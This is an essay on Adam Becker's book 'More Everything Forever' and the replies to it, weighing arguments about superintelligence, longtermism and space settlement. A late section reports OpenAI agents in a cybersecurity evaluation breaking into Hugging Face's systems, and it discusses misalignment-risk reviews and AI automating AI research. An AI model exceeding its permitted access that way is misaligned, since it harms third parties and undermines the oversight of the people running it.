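# Adam Becker's "More Everything Forever" and the replies to it

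## What the book argues and who has answered it

*More Everything Forever* is a 2025 book by the American science journalist Adam Becker about the future that some of the richest people in the technology industry say they want. Becker brings together ideas that are usually treated separately. He connects the hope that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, will end scarcity and death with the fear that it will kill everyone. He also includes Elon Musk's and Jeff Bezos's plans to settle space, and longtermism, a school of moral philosophy that gives great weight to people who do not exist yet. He calls the combination an ideology of technological salvation and argues that it is scientifically unsupported, morally wrong, and very convenient for the people who hold it.

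Becker has a PhD in astrophysics, but he told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that he began the degree expecting to leave academia. His first book, *What Is Real?*, is about the meaning of quantum physics. Basic Books' catalogue page for *More Everything Forever* (2025) lists stints at the Santa Fe Institute and the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. He is therefore a specialist in the book's cosmology, but he covers AI and ethics as a reporter who interviews specialists.

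Becker first met many of these ideas in science fiction, in high school or earlier. In an interview for Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, he recalled thinking they were bad but not very influential. Then billionaires began to fund the people who held them, and after he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area he saw how widely the people around him accepted them. He handed in his final edits two or three days before the November 2024 US presidential election. After that he could change only a word or two here and there, such as updating a passage written when JD Vance was a candidate to say that he had won the vice presidency. Becker's pages on the politics of Silicon Valley therefore predate Musk's work for the second Trump administration, which preoccupied Hendrix when the book came out on 22 April 2025.

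### The movements and the people

Transhumanism, the loosest of the movements in the book, is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. A related idea is the singularity, a predicted point at which AI improves itself so fast that human affairs change in ways no one can foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern form in a 1993 essay. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made it famous. He added dates and predicted that it would end well, with people uploading their minds into computers and living on there.

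Becker's book opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky and his hopes of perfect health and immortality for everyone, as Farrell (2025) notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. Yudkowsky is the central figure among the rationalists, the community around the website LessWrong concerned with better reasoning and the risks of AI. He is much better known for his fears than for his hopes. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* summarizes the story that he and others worked out online, mostly between 2005 and 2008, in which an AI that rapidly improves itself ends up with values nobody intended and human extinction is the default result. Truthdig's interviewer calls him a "cheerleader" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do), an odd label for the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky's combination of hope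 and fear explains why Becker treats the two as one subject. Becker told Truthdig that inevitable utopia and inevitable apocalypse "are just stories that we tell".

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. One of its founders, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, is also the best-known advocate of longtermism. He defines it as the view that making the far future go better is "a key moral priority of our time", in a passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *What We Owe the Future* (2023). His colleague Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Ord puts the chance of such a catastrophe in the next century at one in six. The concept of existential risk comes from Nick Bostrom, another philosopher then at Oxford. Becker visited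 Trajan House, which housed several of their organisations, and interviewed Ord and the futurist Anders Sandberg there but not MacAskill, according to the chapter notes in *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA* (2025) by Manuel Del Río Rodríguez, one of the critics who have answered the book.

Becker also discusses wealthy technology executives and investors. Naked Capitalism's *Book Review* (2025) reports that Musk has suggested a million people could live on Mars by 2050, and that Bezos would "love to see a trillion humans living in the solar system". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks the Earth alone could support 50 billion people. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects AGI soon. The book also discusses the investor Peter Thiel alongside Curtis Yarvin, a writer who wants to replace democracy with something like monarchy. Becker regards Yarvin as an influence on Vance.

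The ties between these people and the thinkers vary considerably in strength. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has paid for much of the Oxford work, and Open Philanthropy, the funder he backs, put tens of millions of dollars into EA institutions. Andreessen's link to Kurzweil is that he takes Kurzweil's ideas very seriously. Becker relies on both funding and enthusiasm as evidence of a common ideology, though they are different kinds of evidence.

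### Technological salvation

Becker says people who hold the ideology believe that technology can solve every problem, that growth must never end, and that humans should transcend their physical limits. His favourite example of the belief in technology is Altman's suggestion that a good way to deal with climate change is to build a superintelligence and ask it for three things, which Becker compares to making three wishes. He illustrates the belief in growth with Bezos's worry that a civilisation will stagnate if its energy use stops growing each year. His examples of the wish to escape physical limits are Kurzweil's idea of uploaded minds and Sandberg, who wears a medallion marking him as a customer for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that someone will one day revive them.

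The more distinctive part of the thesis concerns what believers gain from these ideas. Becker told Hendrix that the ideas give the billionaires a sense of meaning, "moral absolution" and a promise of transcending every boundary, including legal and ethical ones. The three plausibly work together. A man who believes that his company will bring about a permanent paradise for trillions of people would conclude that his work matters more than anyone else's, that the harm it does along the way is small by comparison, and that a regulator who slows it down is keeping humanity from paradise. He could even expect to escape death if the AI arrives in time.

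Becker calls these people "true believers" rather than frauds, and says they have found a philosophy that convinces them that their own interests happily align with those of humanity. He finds their ideas ridiculous on their face, but thinks they need a detailed refutation because these billionaires would not drop a bad idea once it began to hurt them, as a cynic might. This view also separates him from critics who treat talk of superintelligence as mere marketing.

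Becker traces the ideology to a mix of science fiction from the early and middle twentieth century and Christian apocalyptic movements, some of which expected technology to bring about the second coming. He also traces it to eugenics, and says that the notion of general intelligence has a long and racist past. In The Guardian's *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy* (2025), he argues that the technology industry's turn towards Donald Trump was "a homecoming" rather than a sudden break.

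### Four claims in one

Put as strongly as possible, then, the thesis is that a small group with enormous resources is steering the world by a faith which is false, which flatters them, and which excuses the damage they do. That sentence holds several claims that need separate evidence:

1. The predictions about AI, immortality and space lack scientific support.
2. The ethics is wrong, because it treats the universe as a stock of resources from which to extract as much value as possible.
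3. The ideas serve the people who already have money and power.
4. Real problems go neglected. Becker names global warming, inequality and the danger of nuclear war, and says that they call for political solutions.

Becker runs these claims together, which is natural in a polemical book. But each could be true without the others, as one of his own arguments shows. Talking to Hendrix, he supposed for the sake of argument that Altman was right and that superintelligence would arrive within four years. He said it still would not solve climate change, because the world already has most of the technology it needs and lacks the political agreement to use it. If that is correct, the charge of neglect holds even if he is wrong to be sceptical about AI.

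The ethics and the predictions are also independent of each other. A longtermist could accept everything Becker writes about Mars and give her money to pandemic preparedness instead, and someone who doesn't care about the far future could still worry that an AI system will kill her within the decade.

A belief can serve the powerful and still be true. Vaccine manufacturers profit from the belief that vaccines work, and vaccines do work. Becker argues first that the evidence is missing, and then uses the billionaires' interests to explain why they believe anyway, so he does not infer that a belief is false just because it suits billionaires. Readers who find the evidence for advanced AI persuasive don't need this explanation, because it assumes that the evidence is missing.

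The charge of neglect could also be wrong even if the rest of the thesis is right. It depends on the assumption that some of the money and attention now going to AI and rockets would otherwise go to addressing climate change or poverty. That may be true of government subsidies and electricity, but it is less obvious for private fortunes, whose owners might have spent the money on luxuries instead.

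### TESCREAL

Parts of Becker's argument will be familiar from recent debates about AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was a Californian form of transhumanism that flourished in the 1990s and believed in boundless expansion. Cosmism, which has Russian roots, looks forward to humanity spreading through the universe and remaking it. Gebru and Torres hold that the seven movements share members and funders and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. An essay in Scientific American goes further, calling TESCREAL "essentially a theological program" and saying it exists to enrich its high priests.

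Becker's thesis closely resembles the TESCREAL critique. Both group several movements together, trace them to eugenics and compare them to religion. Del Río Rodríguez had expected the book to be a summary of that critique and wrote that the expectation "has proven accurate". A commenter under his post traced one of Becker's footnotes to an article by Torres. But TESCREAL is a list of movements, which raises the question of who belongs to which, whereas Becker defines the ideology he criticizes by what people believe. This lets him include Bezos, who is clearly neither a rationalist nor an effective altruist.

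Both versions are less accurate because they are so broad. The *Scientific American* essay says effective altruists neglect present suffering for the sake of a better world centuries from now. That describes some longtermists, but not the effective altruists who pay for malaria nets and cash transfers to the very poor.

### Reviews and replies

The press liked the book. Publishers Weekly called it a "biting study", and Science News put Becker's conclusion in its headline, *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*. In *Book Review*, Karpf praised "a serious treatment of unserious ideas" and considered assigning it to his students to spare them the originals. Hachette UK's edition followed the American one on 8 May 2025. The shop page for the Basic Books paperback, due in the United States on 26 January 2027, advertises the book as one of Kirkus's best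 of 2025.

The book has continued to receive praise. Farrell republished his review in October 2026 as *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, with a note calling Becker's work a "great book". A month later the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, endorsed the book's central contrast between social and technological problems. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's praise on the publisher's page should count slightly less, because she is one of the experts Becker relies on in the book. A reviewer excerpted on Book Marks admired the book but wondered whether the argument "occasionally goes too far", since most technologists are less blinkered than Becker sometimes suggests.

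Three writers have answered Becker at length, and none of them speaks for a movement. Del Río Rodríguez had been summarising the book chapter by chapter, and he posted his notes on the fourth, which deals with effective altruism (EA), on the Effective Altruism Forum. He describes himself as neither a longtermist nor a utilitarian, and probably not an effective altruist. He considers Becker's political criticism legitimate but also "deeply, incorrigibly wrong and sectarian". His main complaint is that the chapter has hardly anything on EA's work against poverty and nothing on how much of their own incomes MacAskill and Ord give away (up to 50 and 30 per cent respectively).

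David Wood, a British futurist who wrote *The Singularity Principles*, agrees with Becker on several points despite titling his reply *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* (2025). He gives "three cheers" to the criticism of the billionaires, who in his view overrate their own abilities, underestimate how hard it is to live on other planets and disregard their critics. He shares Becker's alarm about the climate and some of his distaste for longtermism, though he finds the rebuttals of it weak. He disagrees with Becker about AI because he believes that systems beyond human control are a real possibility, and that readers who enjoy seeing rich men mocked will come away complacent about the danger. Wood has a stake in the matter because he has lectured since 2021 on the confusions of both singularity enthusiasts and their critics.

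The angriest reply is *The penalty of Adams*, an essay for the *Journal of Posthuman Studies* by Milan Ćirković (2026), an astronomer in Belgrade. It defends transhumanism, the study of existential risk and the settlement of space, and treats Becker's book as a socialist pamphlet against all three. Some of the essay is abuse, but some of its criticism is fair. For example, Ćirković points out that Becker writes of Silicon Valley's "kept futurists" and a few pages later acknowledges a grant from what Ćirković calls a billionaire's foundation.

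Ćirković and Wood, however, disagree about the danger of AI. Wood's complaint is that Becker leaves people too relaxed about it, while Ćirković thinks they worry too much. He calls the inference that advanced AI will exterminate humanity because it is the next step in evolution "unsupported nonsense".

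## Is superintelligence a real prospect?

Becker thinks superintelligence is not a real prospect, though he says so more firmly in some interviews than in others. In *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, he told Benjamin Riley that he does not regard the quest to build an AI as foolish or doomed. He thinks it worth finding out what kind of machine, if any, could do everything that humans do. He objects to the naive idea of intelligence that he met in the subcultures the book describes. On Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast StarTalk, in *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, he went much further, calling the notion of a godlike AI "incoherent" and saying that it was not coming because it makes no sense.

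A person could agree with everything Becker told Riley and still expect superintelligence within ten years. To support what he said on StarTalk, Becker has to argue that nobody can build such a machine, or at least that nobody is close. He gives several arguments for this, and Wood has replied to most of them. Wood calls them strawmen, weak versions of the case that he and others actually make, so it matters whether Wood reports Becker correctly, and he usually does.

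### A term without a definition

The last chapter of the book describes a dinner with people who work on AI in Silicon Valley. Everyone talked about how long it would take to reach AGI, and nobody had a definition of it. Becker went through the candidates in an interview with Gil Duran, in *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*. The usual one, a machine of human-level intelligence, explains neither "human level" nor "intelligence". OpenAI's charter, as Becker paraphrases it, requires a machine that can do anything economically productive that people do. He finds this impoverished, because it leaves out taking a walk with a friend or cycling down a steep hill in Berkeley. (The charter is a little more modest than that. It speaks of systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".)

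He suspects that the real definition comes from fictional characters. When he was a boy, "AI" meant Commander Data from *Star Trek* or HAL 9000. Then companies gave the name to programs that generate text and images, and they needed a new name for machines like Data and HAL.

Becker is right that this vagueness is a problem for forecasts. If one guest at the dinner says five years and another says fifteen, they may be picturing different machines rather than disagreeing. But he also treats the vagueness as a reason to think that nothing is coming, and that doesn't follow. Suppose a security firm tests an AI system on a hundred practice networks and it breaks into sixty. The firm has measured an ability that threatens a bank with a similar network, even if its staff disagree about what intelligence is.

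In his reply, Wood asks whether an AI can observe, predict, plan ways of intervening in the world and learn from the results, and whether it does so beyond human understanding and control. Those abilities come in degrees, and people can test for them. Ćirković likewise calls the possibility of superintelligence an empirical matter, which humanity will settle unless it goes extinct first. This slightly overstates the case, since an experiment cannot settle a question that nobody has stated clearly. Experiments can settle narrower questions, such as whether a machine can run a company or design a better machine, and most of what people hope or fear from superintelligence depends on the answers.

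### Can anyone turn intelligence up?

In the classic argument for a singularity, people build a machine as intelligent as they are. Since people could design that machine, it can do design work too, and it produces a slightly more intelligent successor. The successor is an even better designer, and the process repeats until the machines are far beyond anyone's comprehension. Becker told Duran that the argument treats intelligence as a single number that can be increased. It also assumes that a more intelligent machine would know how to build an even more intelligent one.

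Becker argues against the picture of intelligence as a dial, saying that skill belongs to particular fields. When Peter Thiel suggested that physicists should have to work on AI or longevity instead, Becker answered that a world-class string theorist would not necessarily be good at either, even with training. He also told Truthdig that Einstein would not have become the world's greatest psychotherapist by taking up Freud. Riley agreed, saying that one of the founding insights of cognitive science is that knowledge is relatively specific to its domain.

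Becker told Hendrix that he doesn't think general intelligence "is a thing". Psychologists do use the term, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They call the statistical factor that summarises this pattern *g*. But *g* describes differences between people and does not show that each person has a single faculty that an engineer could find and amplify. Becker is entitled to be suspicious of anyone who assumes it does.

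Wood imagines a group of chimpanzees reassuring one another in the same way. They reason that they will stay in control of their own destiny because there is no single quantity *h* by which humans outdo them, and because they are better than humans at several things. The joke works as an argument against complacency, since humans came to dominate chimpanzees by being better at the things that decide dominance, and being better climbers did not help the chimpanzees. But it does not support the idea of intelligence as a single dial, or the rapid runaway that is supposed to follow from it.

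Another weakness of Becker's examples is that they are all about people. A string theorist who wants to become a biologist has to spend years of a single career learning biology, but a company can train one model on the literature of physics, biology and law together. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, told MIT's Poggio Lab that he finds it "extremely confusing" when colleagues deny that today's models have general intelligence. He admits that the models are jagged, meaning very good at some tasks and oddly bad at others, but says they are better than he is at many things. He seems to use "general" to mean broad, while Becker uses it to mean having a single underlying faculty. They could both be right, and breadth is enough to make a machine powerful.

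### Chips, data and brains

Becker next argues against Kurzweil, who considers Moore's law one instance of a law of accelerating returns. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil traces accelerating returns back to the beginning of the universe and forward to a singularity in about 2045. Becker replied on StarTalk that the only law of nature about exponential trends is that they end. Moore's law was a business decision, which chip makers sustained by spending more and more on each doubling. They could not have continued for ever, because nobody can make a silicon transistor smaller than a silicon atom. Becker also told Duran that technology is not changing at a record pace. He thinks the late nineteenth century was faster, because over one lifetime starting then, people went from messages carried by horse or boat to the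 telegraph, radio and television.

This is a good argument against Kurzweil, whose dates depend on the doublings continuing. Wood doesn't dispute that trends slow down. He asks whether further progress is possible, and lists where it could come from: chips designed for AI, very large numbers of chips networked together, new architectures, and methods that make a model reason step by step. He sees no reason why the human brain should be the best possible device for predicting and planning. He cares about whether progress reaches the point where AIs improve the design of later AIs, which could happen even if progress is uneven. Airliners are no faster today than in the 1960s, but they had already transformed travel by the time they stopped getting faster.

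Wood's list shows that progress could continue, but not how far. Becker's remark about cost also applies to AI, where companies have spent sharply more to achieve each advance.

Training data might also run out or get worse. According to Science News, Becker asked ChatGPT whether the Great Wall of China was the only artificial structure visible from Spain. ChatGPT said no, and that the Eiffel Tower and the skyscrapers of Dubai were also visible from there. Becker expects such fabrications to continue until someone builds an AI that understands how words relate to the things they stand for. He thinks more training data will not help, because the internet is filling up with chatbot output, and models trained on it may degenerate into producing nonsense. Wood replies that developers can carefully construct synthetic data instead of scraping whatever is online.

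The argument about brains is harder to assess, because Wood's version of it is hard to reconcile with what Becker has said elsewhere. According to Wood, Becker believes that superintelligence would require completely understanding the human brain and copying it in minute detail. Both are a long way off. Single neurons appear to carry out significant computation, other types of brain cell also contribute to intelligence, and brain scanning has made little progress. Wood replies that the field abandoned this approach when deep neural networks took off in 2012. Engineers now *grow* their systems by starting with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers and letting a training procedure change them until the network performs well. No one has to know in advance how the network will do so, or how a brain does.

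That is a sound reply to anyone who thinks a machine must copy the brain. But Becker told Riley that it is worth asking what kind of machine could do what people do, which leaves room for a machine quite unlike a brain. When he brought up the body with Duran, he was rejecting mind uploading: "We don't haunt our bodies. We are our bodies." The brain's complexity is a serious obstacle to uploading, which would require copying a particular brain, but a much smaller obstacle to an AI that engineers train from scratch.

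### Surveys and uncertainty

People who take the danger seriously often point out that AI researchers do too. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts invited about 4,271 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences to take a survey, and 738 of them, or 17 per cent, answered at least some of it. Among the respondents, 48 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. In public debate this became the claim that half of all AI researchers see a 10 per cent risk of AI killing everyone. The writer Mathias Sundin rejected that claim in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* and pointed readers to a fact-check by Melanie Mitchell. She objects, as Becker does, that such surveys rely on vague concepts and unrepresentative samples.

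The surveys are the best evidence of vagueness. Researchers gave dates for both "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the full automation of labour, when machines can do the same for every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but in the 2023 survey the respondents as a group put a 50 per cent chance on the tasks by 2047 and on the occupations by 2116. Katja Grace (2022), who leads the surveys, acknowledged the difficulty when she announced the previous round. She left out of her headline date of 2059 the questions about full automation, which she called conceptually similar and which had drawn "strikingly later estimates" in 2016. If a change of wording can move the forecast by 69 years, the forecast is too unreliable to plan around.

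The sample is more contested. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (and not the Mitchell whom Becker relies on), received an invitation and ignored it. She suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the people who do reply are more likely to be junior or keen to have their voices heard. In their defence, the organisers note in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they asked about extinction in four different wordings and got similar answers, with a median of 5 per cent on three and 10 per cent on the other. They add that 95 per cent of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. The completion rate accounts for people who gave up halfway, but not for those who, like Margaret Mitchell, never started.

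The surveys are weak evidence of how large the risk is, but they show that many people who build these systems consider extinction possible. This counts against the claim that only billionaires and their favourite thinkers believe it. Expert estimates also vary widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts it at practically zero.

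Wood complains that whenever two experts disagree in this way, Becker sides with the sceptic, and that he treats uncertainty about doom as a reason not to worry about it. Wood compares this with denying the danger of climate change on the grounds that forecasts differ and so there is plenty of time. People usually treat expert disagreement about a danger as a reason for caution, as they would if two engineers disagreed about whether a bridge would fall.

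The principle is sound, but it describes Becker badly, because he does not argue from uncertainty. He told Hendrix that the singularity is not coming, and Socrates (2025), in *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech’s Future Myths*, quotes him as saying that "we are solving imaginary future problems". Ignoring an imaginary danger is reasonable, and Ćirković, a critic of Becker, says that he loses no sleep over vampires. But Becker is far more certain than his arguments allow. None of his arguments about definitions, dials or transistors shows that a dangerous machine is impossible.

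### The record since the book came out

Sam Altman had said he expected AGI within four years. In April 2025 Becker told Hendrix that the companies would announce it but that it would not exist "in a meaningful way". The four years run until early 2029, so Becker's prediction has not been proved wrong. It is hard to see what would prove it wrong, however, because he never said what a meaningful arrival would look like, and Altman's forecast suffers equally from the lack of a definition.

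His description of the technology has aged less well. He told Duran that current systems were "automatic text and image generation engines" and not AI at all. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain broad class, acting on an infinite-dimensional space, must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Mathematicians had worked on it for decades. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, and a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

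This result also weakens the argument from hallucination. A model that invents the view from Spain can still be extremely useful in a field where a checker rejects every false step. Mathematics is unusually easy to check in this way, so a proof is little evidence of how well the same model would judge a policy or a person.

For the singularity, the more relevant evidence is about AI research itself, because Becker had said that no one justifies the step from an intelligent machine to a machine that builds better ones. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. AI is therefore doing part of the work of making AI. This is only the beginning of the process that Wood worries about,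 because people still choose the tasks and the agents fail at more than half of them. The same figures give Becker some support on the dial. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, which one would not expect if a single quantity were going up.

AI agents have also caused harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. The independent evaluator METR examined the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Investigating it did not require deciding whether the agents were AGI.

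The computer scientist Cal Newport draws a sceptical lesson from the same event in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that OpenAI took an ordinary kind of software agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran large numbers of them in a poorly secured environment. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the motorway in the hope that one will go long enough without crashing to win a contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" than extinction, and thinks all of it is avoidable. He thinks superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is many key innovations away. Making language models larger won't be nearly enough, he says, and the idea that the models will work out the rest by themselves is one futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

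He may be right about the missing innovations. But an idea's age isn't evidence against it, and OpenAI's figures make self-improvement look less like a figure of speech than he suggests. His account of the break-in is also less comforting than he intends, because one way people could lose control of AI is through a company's negligence with a powerful system.

Newport does help Becker against one of Ćirković's objections. Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence an impossible fantasy and then demanding heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. The two positions are consistent if the attempt to build it does the damage. A town can reasonably stop a firm from digging for gold that isn't there if the digging will poison the river. Becker told Hendrix that the companies would fail to get AGI and would wreck the world along the way.

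Current systems do not yet seem able to cause a catastrophe on their own. METR's best guess, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. This is the best recent evidence on Becker's side, and it counts against claims that the disaster is already under way. But METR based this judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or the training meant to make them behave, so the reassurance weakens as the models improve.

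Becker told Duran that there was essentially no reason to expect a singularity "anytime soon or possibly ever". The results of 2026 make the "anytime soon" part of that prediction much riskier than it was then. His doubts about Kurzweil's law and uploaded minds are as strong as before. So is his point about the climate, since a machine that can settle the invariant subspace problem still can't make a parliament pass a carbon tax.

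## How much should the far future and space settlement count?

Becker's objection to longtermism concerns how much people alive today owe to people who may live thousands or millions of years from now, and it doesn't depend on what AI can do. Longtermists argue that a life that begins in the year 5000 matters as much as one that begins today, and that there may be an enormous number of future lives. They add that some of what people do now, above all whether they let humanity destroy itself, will determine whether those later people exist and how well they live.

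Future people could vastly outnumber those alive today even if humanity never leaves Earth. A stable population of eight billion people who each live for eighty years has about 100 million births a year. Over a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, that adds up to 100 trillion people. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this kind of reasoning to separate longtermism from the more exotic ideas that critics attach to it. According to the post, a longtermist doesn't have to count simulated people or be a total utilitarian, someone who thinks the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. Ord also appeals to virtue and to what people owe their ancestors. He wants humanity to go through a "Long Reflection" before it settles space on any scale, after which it could decide to stay on Earth.

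In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord also broke down his 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe by cause. According to David Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Ord put the risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 and the combined risk from asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural dangers at 1 in 10,000. Ord attributes most of the rest to engineered diseases and AI. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. Ord is not unusually pessimistic for his field. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100.

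### Mars and the limits to growth

Becker grew up assuming that humanity's future lay among the stars, but he later concluded that "we're not going to go to space" and that going would not make things better, as he told a Harvard audience (Harvard Gazette, *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?*). Mars, where Musk wants to build a city, has less than 1 per cent of the Earth's air pressure, toxic salts in its soil, and no global magnetic field to keep off radiation. Colonists would have to manufacture their own air. Until they could also manufacture every spare part, they would die soon after the supply ships stopped coming, so an early colony would be poor insurance against a disaster on Earth. Wood agrees with Becker here and calls Musk naive for thinking it would be fairly easy to terraform Mars (re-engineer it so that people could live there).

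Bezos prefers giant artificial habitats. As a schoolboy in Florida, he took the idea from the physicist Gerard O'Neill. A reviewer for The Space Review (2025) conceded that such habitats seem little closer than they did in 1975. But the reviewer was puzzled that Becker blames this on the failure of the mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher that O'Neill hoped would throw material off the Moon. That puzzlement is fair, because one launcher that nobody built is weak evidence about what other launchers might do.

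Becker does better against Bezos's reason for going, which is that energy use must keep growing. If it grows by 3 per cent a year from a starting level P₀, it reaches a level P after

t = ln(P/P₀) / ln(1.03) years.

The world now uses about 20 terawatts, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight strike the Earth. The formula gives about 300 years until people use energy as fast as that sunlight delivers it. They would need the Sun's entire output, about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ terawatts, after about 1,030 years. Bezos could answer that the limit on Earth is why people must move into space, but taking over the whole solar system would allow little more than 700 more years of growth. After about 1,850 years, people would need the output of every star in the Milky Way, which light takes around 100,000 years to cross.

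Growth at a fixed rate therefore ends fairly soon on a timescale of a billion years. People could still settle space, since a colony could last for ages while using the same amount of energy every year. The future could also still hold many people, because the 100 trillion in the earlier example belong to a population that never grows. The argument therefore counts against Bezos's view but not Ord's.

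### Tiny probabilities and vast numbers

Becker's first ethical objection is that longtermist calculations give unstable advice. The best-known calculation is Bostrom's, which Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Without counting space colonies or software minds, Bostrom estimated that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives.

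Suppose a foundation can either buy malaria nets that will save 10,000 people or fund a project that might make extinction slightly less likely, and that extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives. The project saves a million lives on average if it lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻¹⁰, but only a hundred if the reduction is 10⁻¹⁴. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish one chance in ten billion from one in a hundred trillion, so the foundation's decision depends on a guess. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing over your wallet.

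Del Río Rodríguez dislikes these muggings as much as Becker does, and calls the probabilities behind them "bullshit". But he thinks anyone who accepts that morality means maximising the number of good experiences will find the muggings hard to avoid.

A longtermist can also deny that the probabilities are tiny. The reply to Torres suggests that good policies, such as strong arms control, might cut existential risk by between 1 and 10 per cent. Cutting Ord's estimated 1 in 6 risk by 1 per cent would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 600. If the catastrophe would have killed everyone, then even without counting future people, that reduction would save about 13 million lives in expectation.

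This is a good answer for governments, which can sign treaties. It helps a single donor less, because one donor's contribution to a treaty may be so small that its value is again a guess. It also makes longtermism less distinctive, because someone with no interest in the year 5000 would also want to save those 13 million people.

Becker's other ethical objection is to the aim itself. He calls utilitarianism "ethical Taylorism", after Frederick Taylor, the engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch to get more work out of them. The total view implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. Becker also compares the reasoning to that of Lenin and Mao, who thought their ends justified their means.

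Del Río Rodríguez considers that comparison ignorant or dishonest. He says nearly all utilitarians hold that people should almost always respect rules and social norms and should cultivate honesty, because calculating each act separately tends to turn out badly. He adds that large numbers are a problem for rival theories too, since someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may hesitate if the number saved is 100,000.

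He is right about Lenin. But a utilitarian who keeps her promises because doing so has good consequences still treats welfare as a quantity to maximise, which was Becker's complaint about Taylorism. The point about large numbers is also weaker than it looks, because the 100,000 people will certainly die, while most of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ may never exist whatever anyone does. Becker would be more persuasive if he had a worked-out alternative, but Wood found only "very empty generalities".

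### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, gives Becker a different kind of argument. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that expected value is the right guide and even that a world with more happy people is better. But he argues that high estimates of existential risk, which seem to make prevention urgent, weaken the longtermist case.

Suppose each century of human life is worth *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. If people survive this century, it and all later centuries are together worth *v/r* on average, which is five centuries of human life at a risk of 20 per cent. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, the chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v/r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth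 of a century of human life, whether the risk began at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Even removing it completely is worth only one century, because the people who survive still face the same risk in the next.

To get a much larger value, longtermists who think the risk is high need the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives this period. In Thorstad's calculations, the value depends heavily on how far and how soon the risk falls. If the 20 per cent risk lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If it falls only to 1 per cent, the same cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the cut is again worth about a tenth of a century.

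Becker quotes Thorstad as saying that humanity could survive for a billion years only if the average annual risk were no higher than one in a billion. Even at that level of risk, the chance of surviving that long would be only about 37 per cent, since (1 − 10⁻⁹) to the power of a billion is about 0.37. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century is equivalent to about 1 in 550 per year, so the risk would have to fall by a factor of nearly two million.

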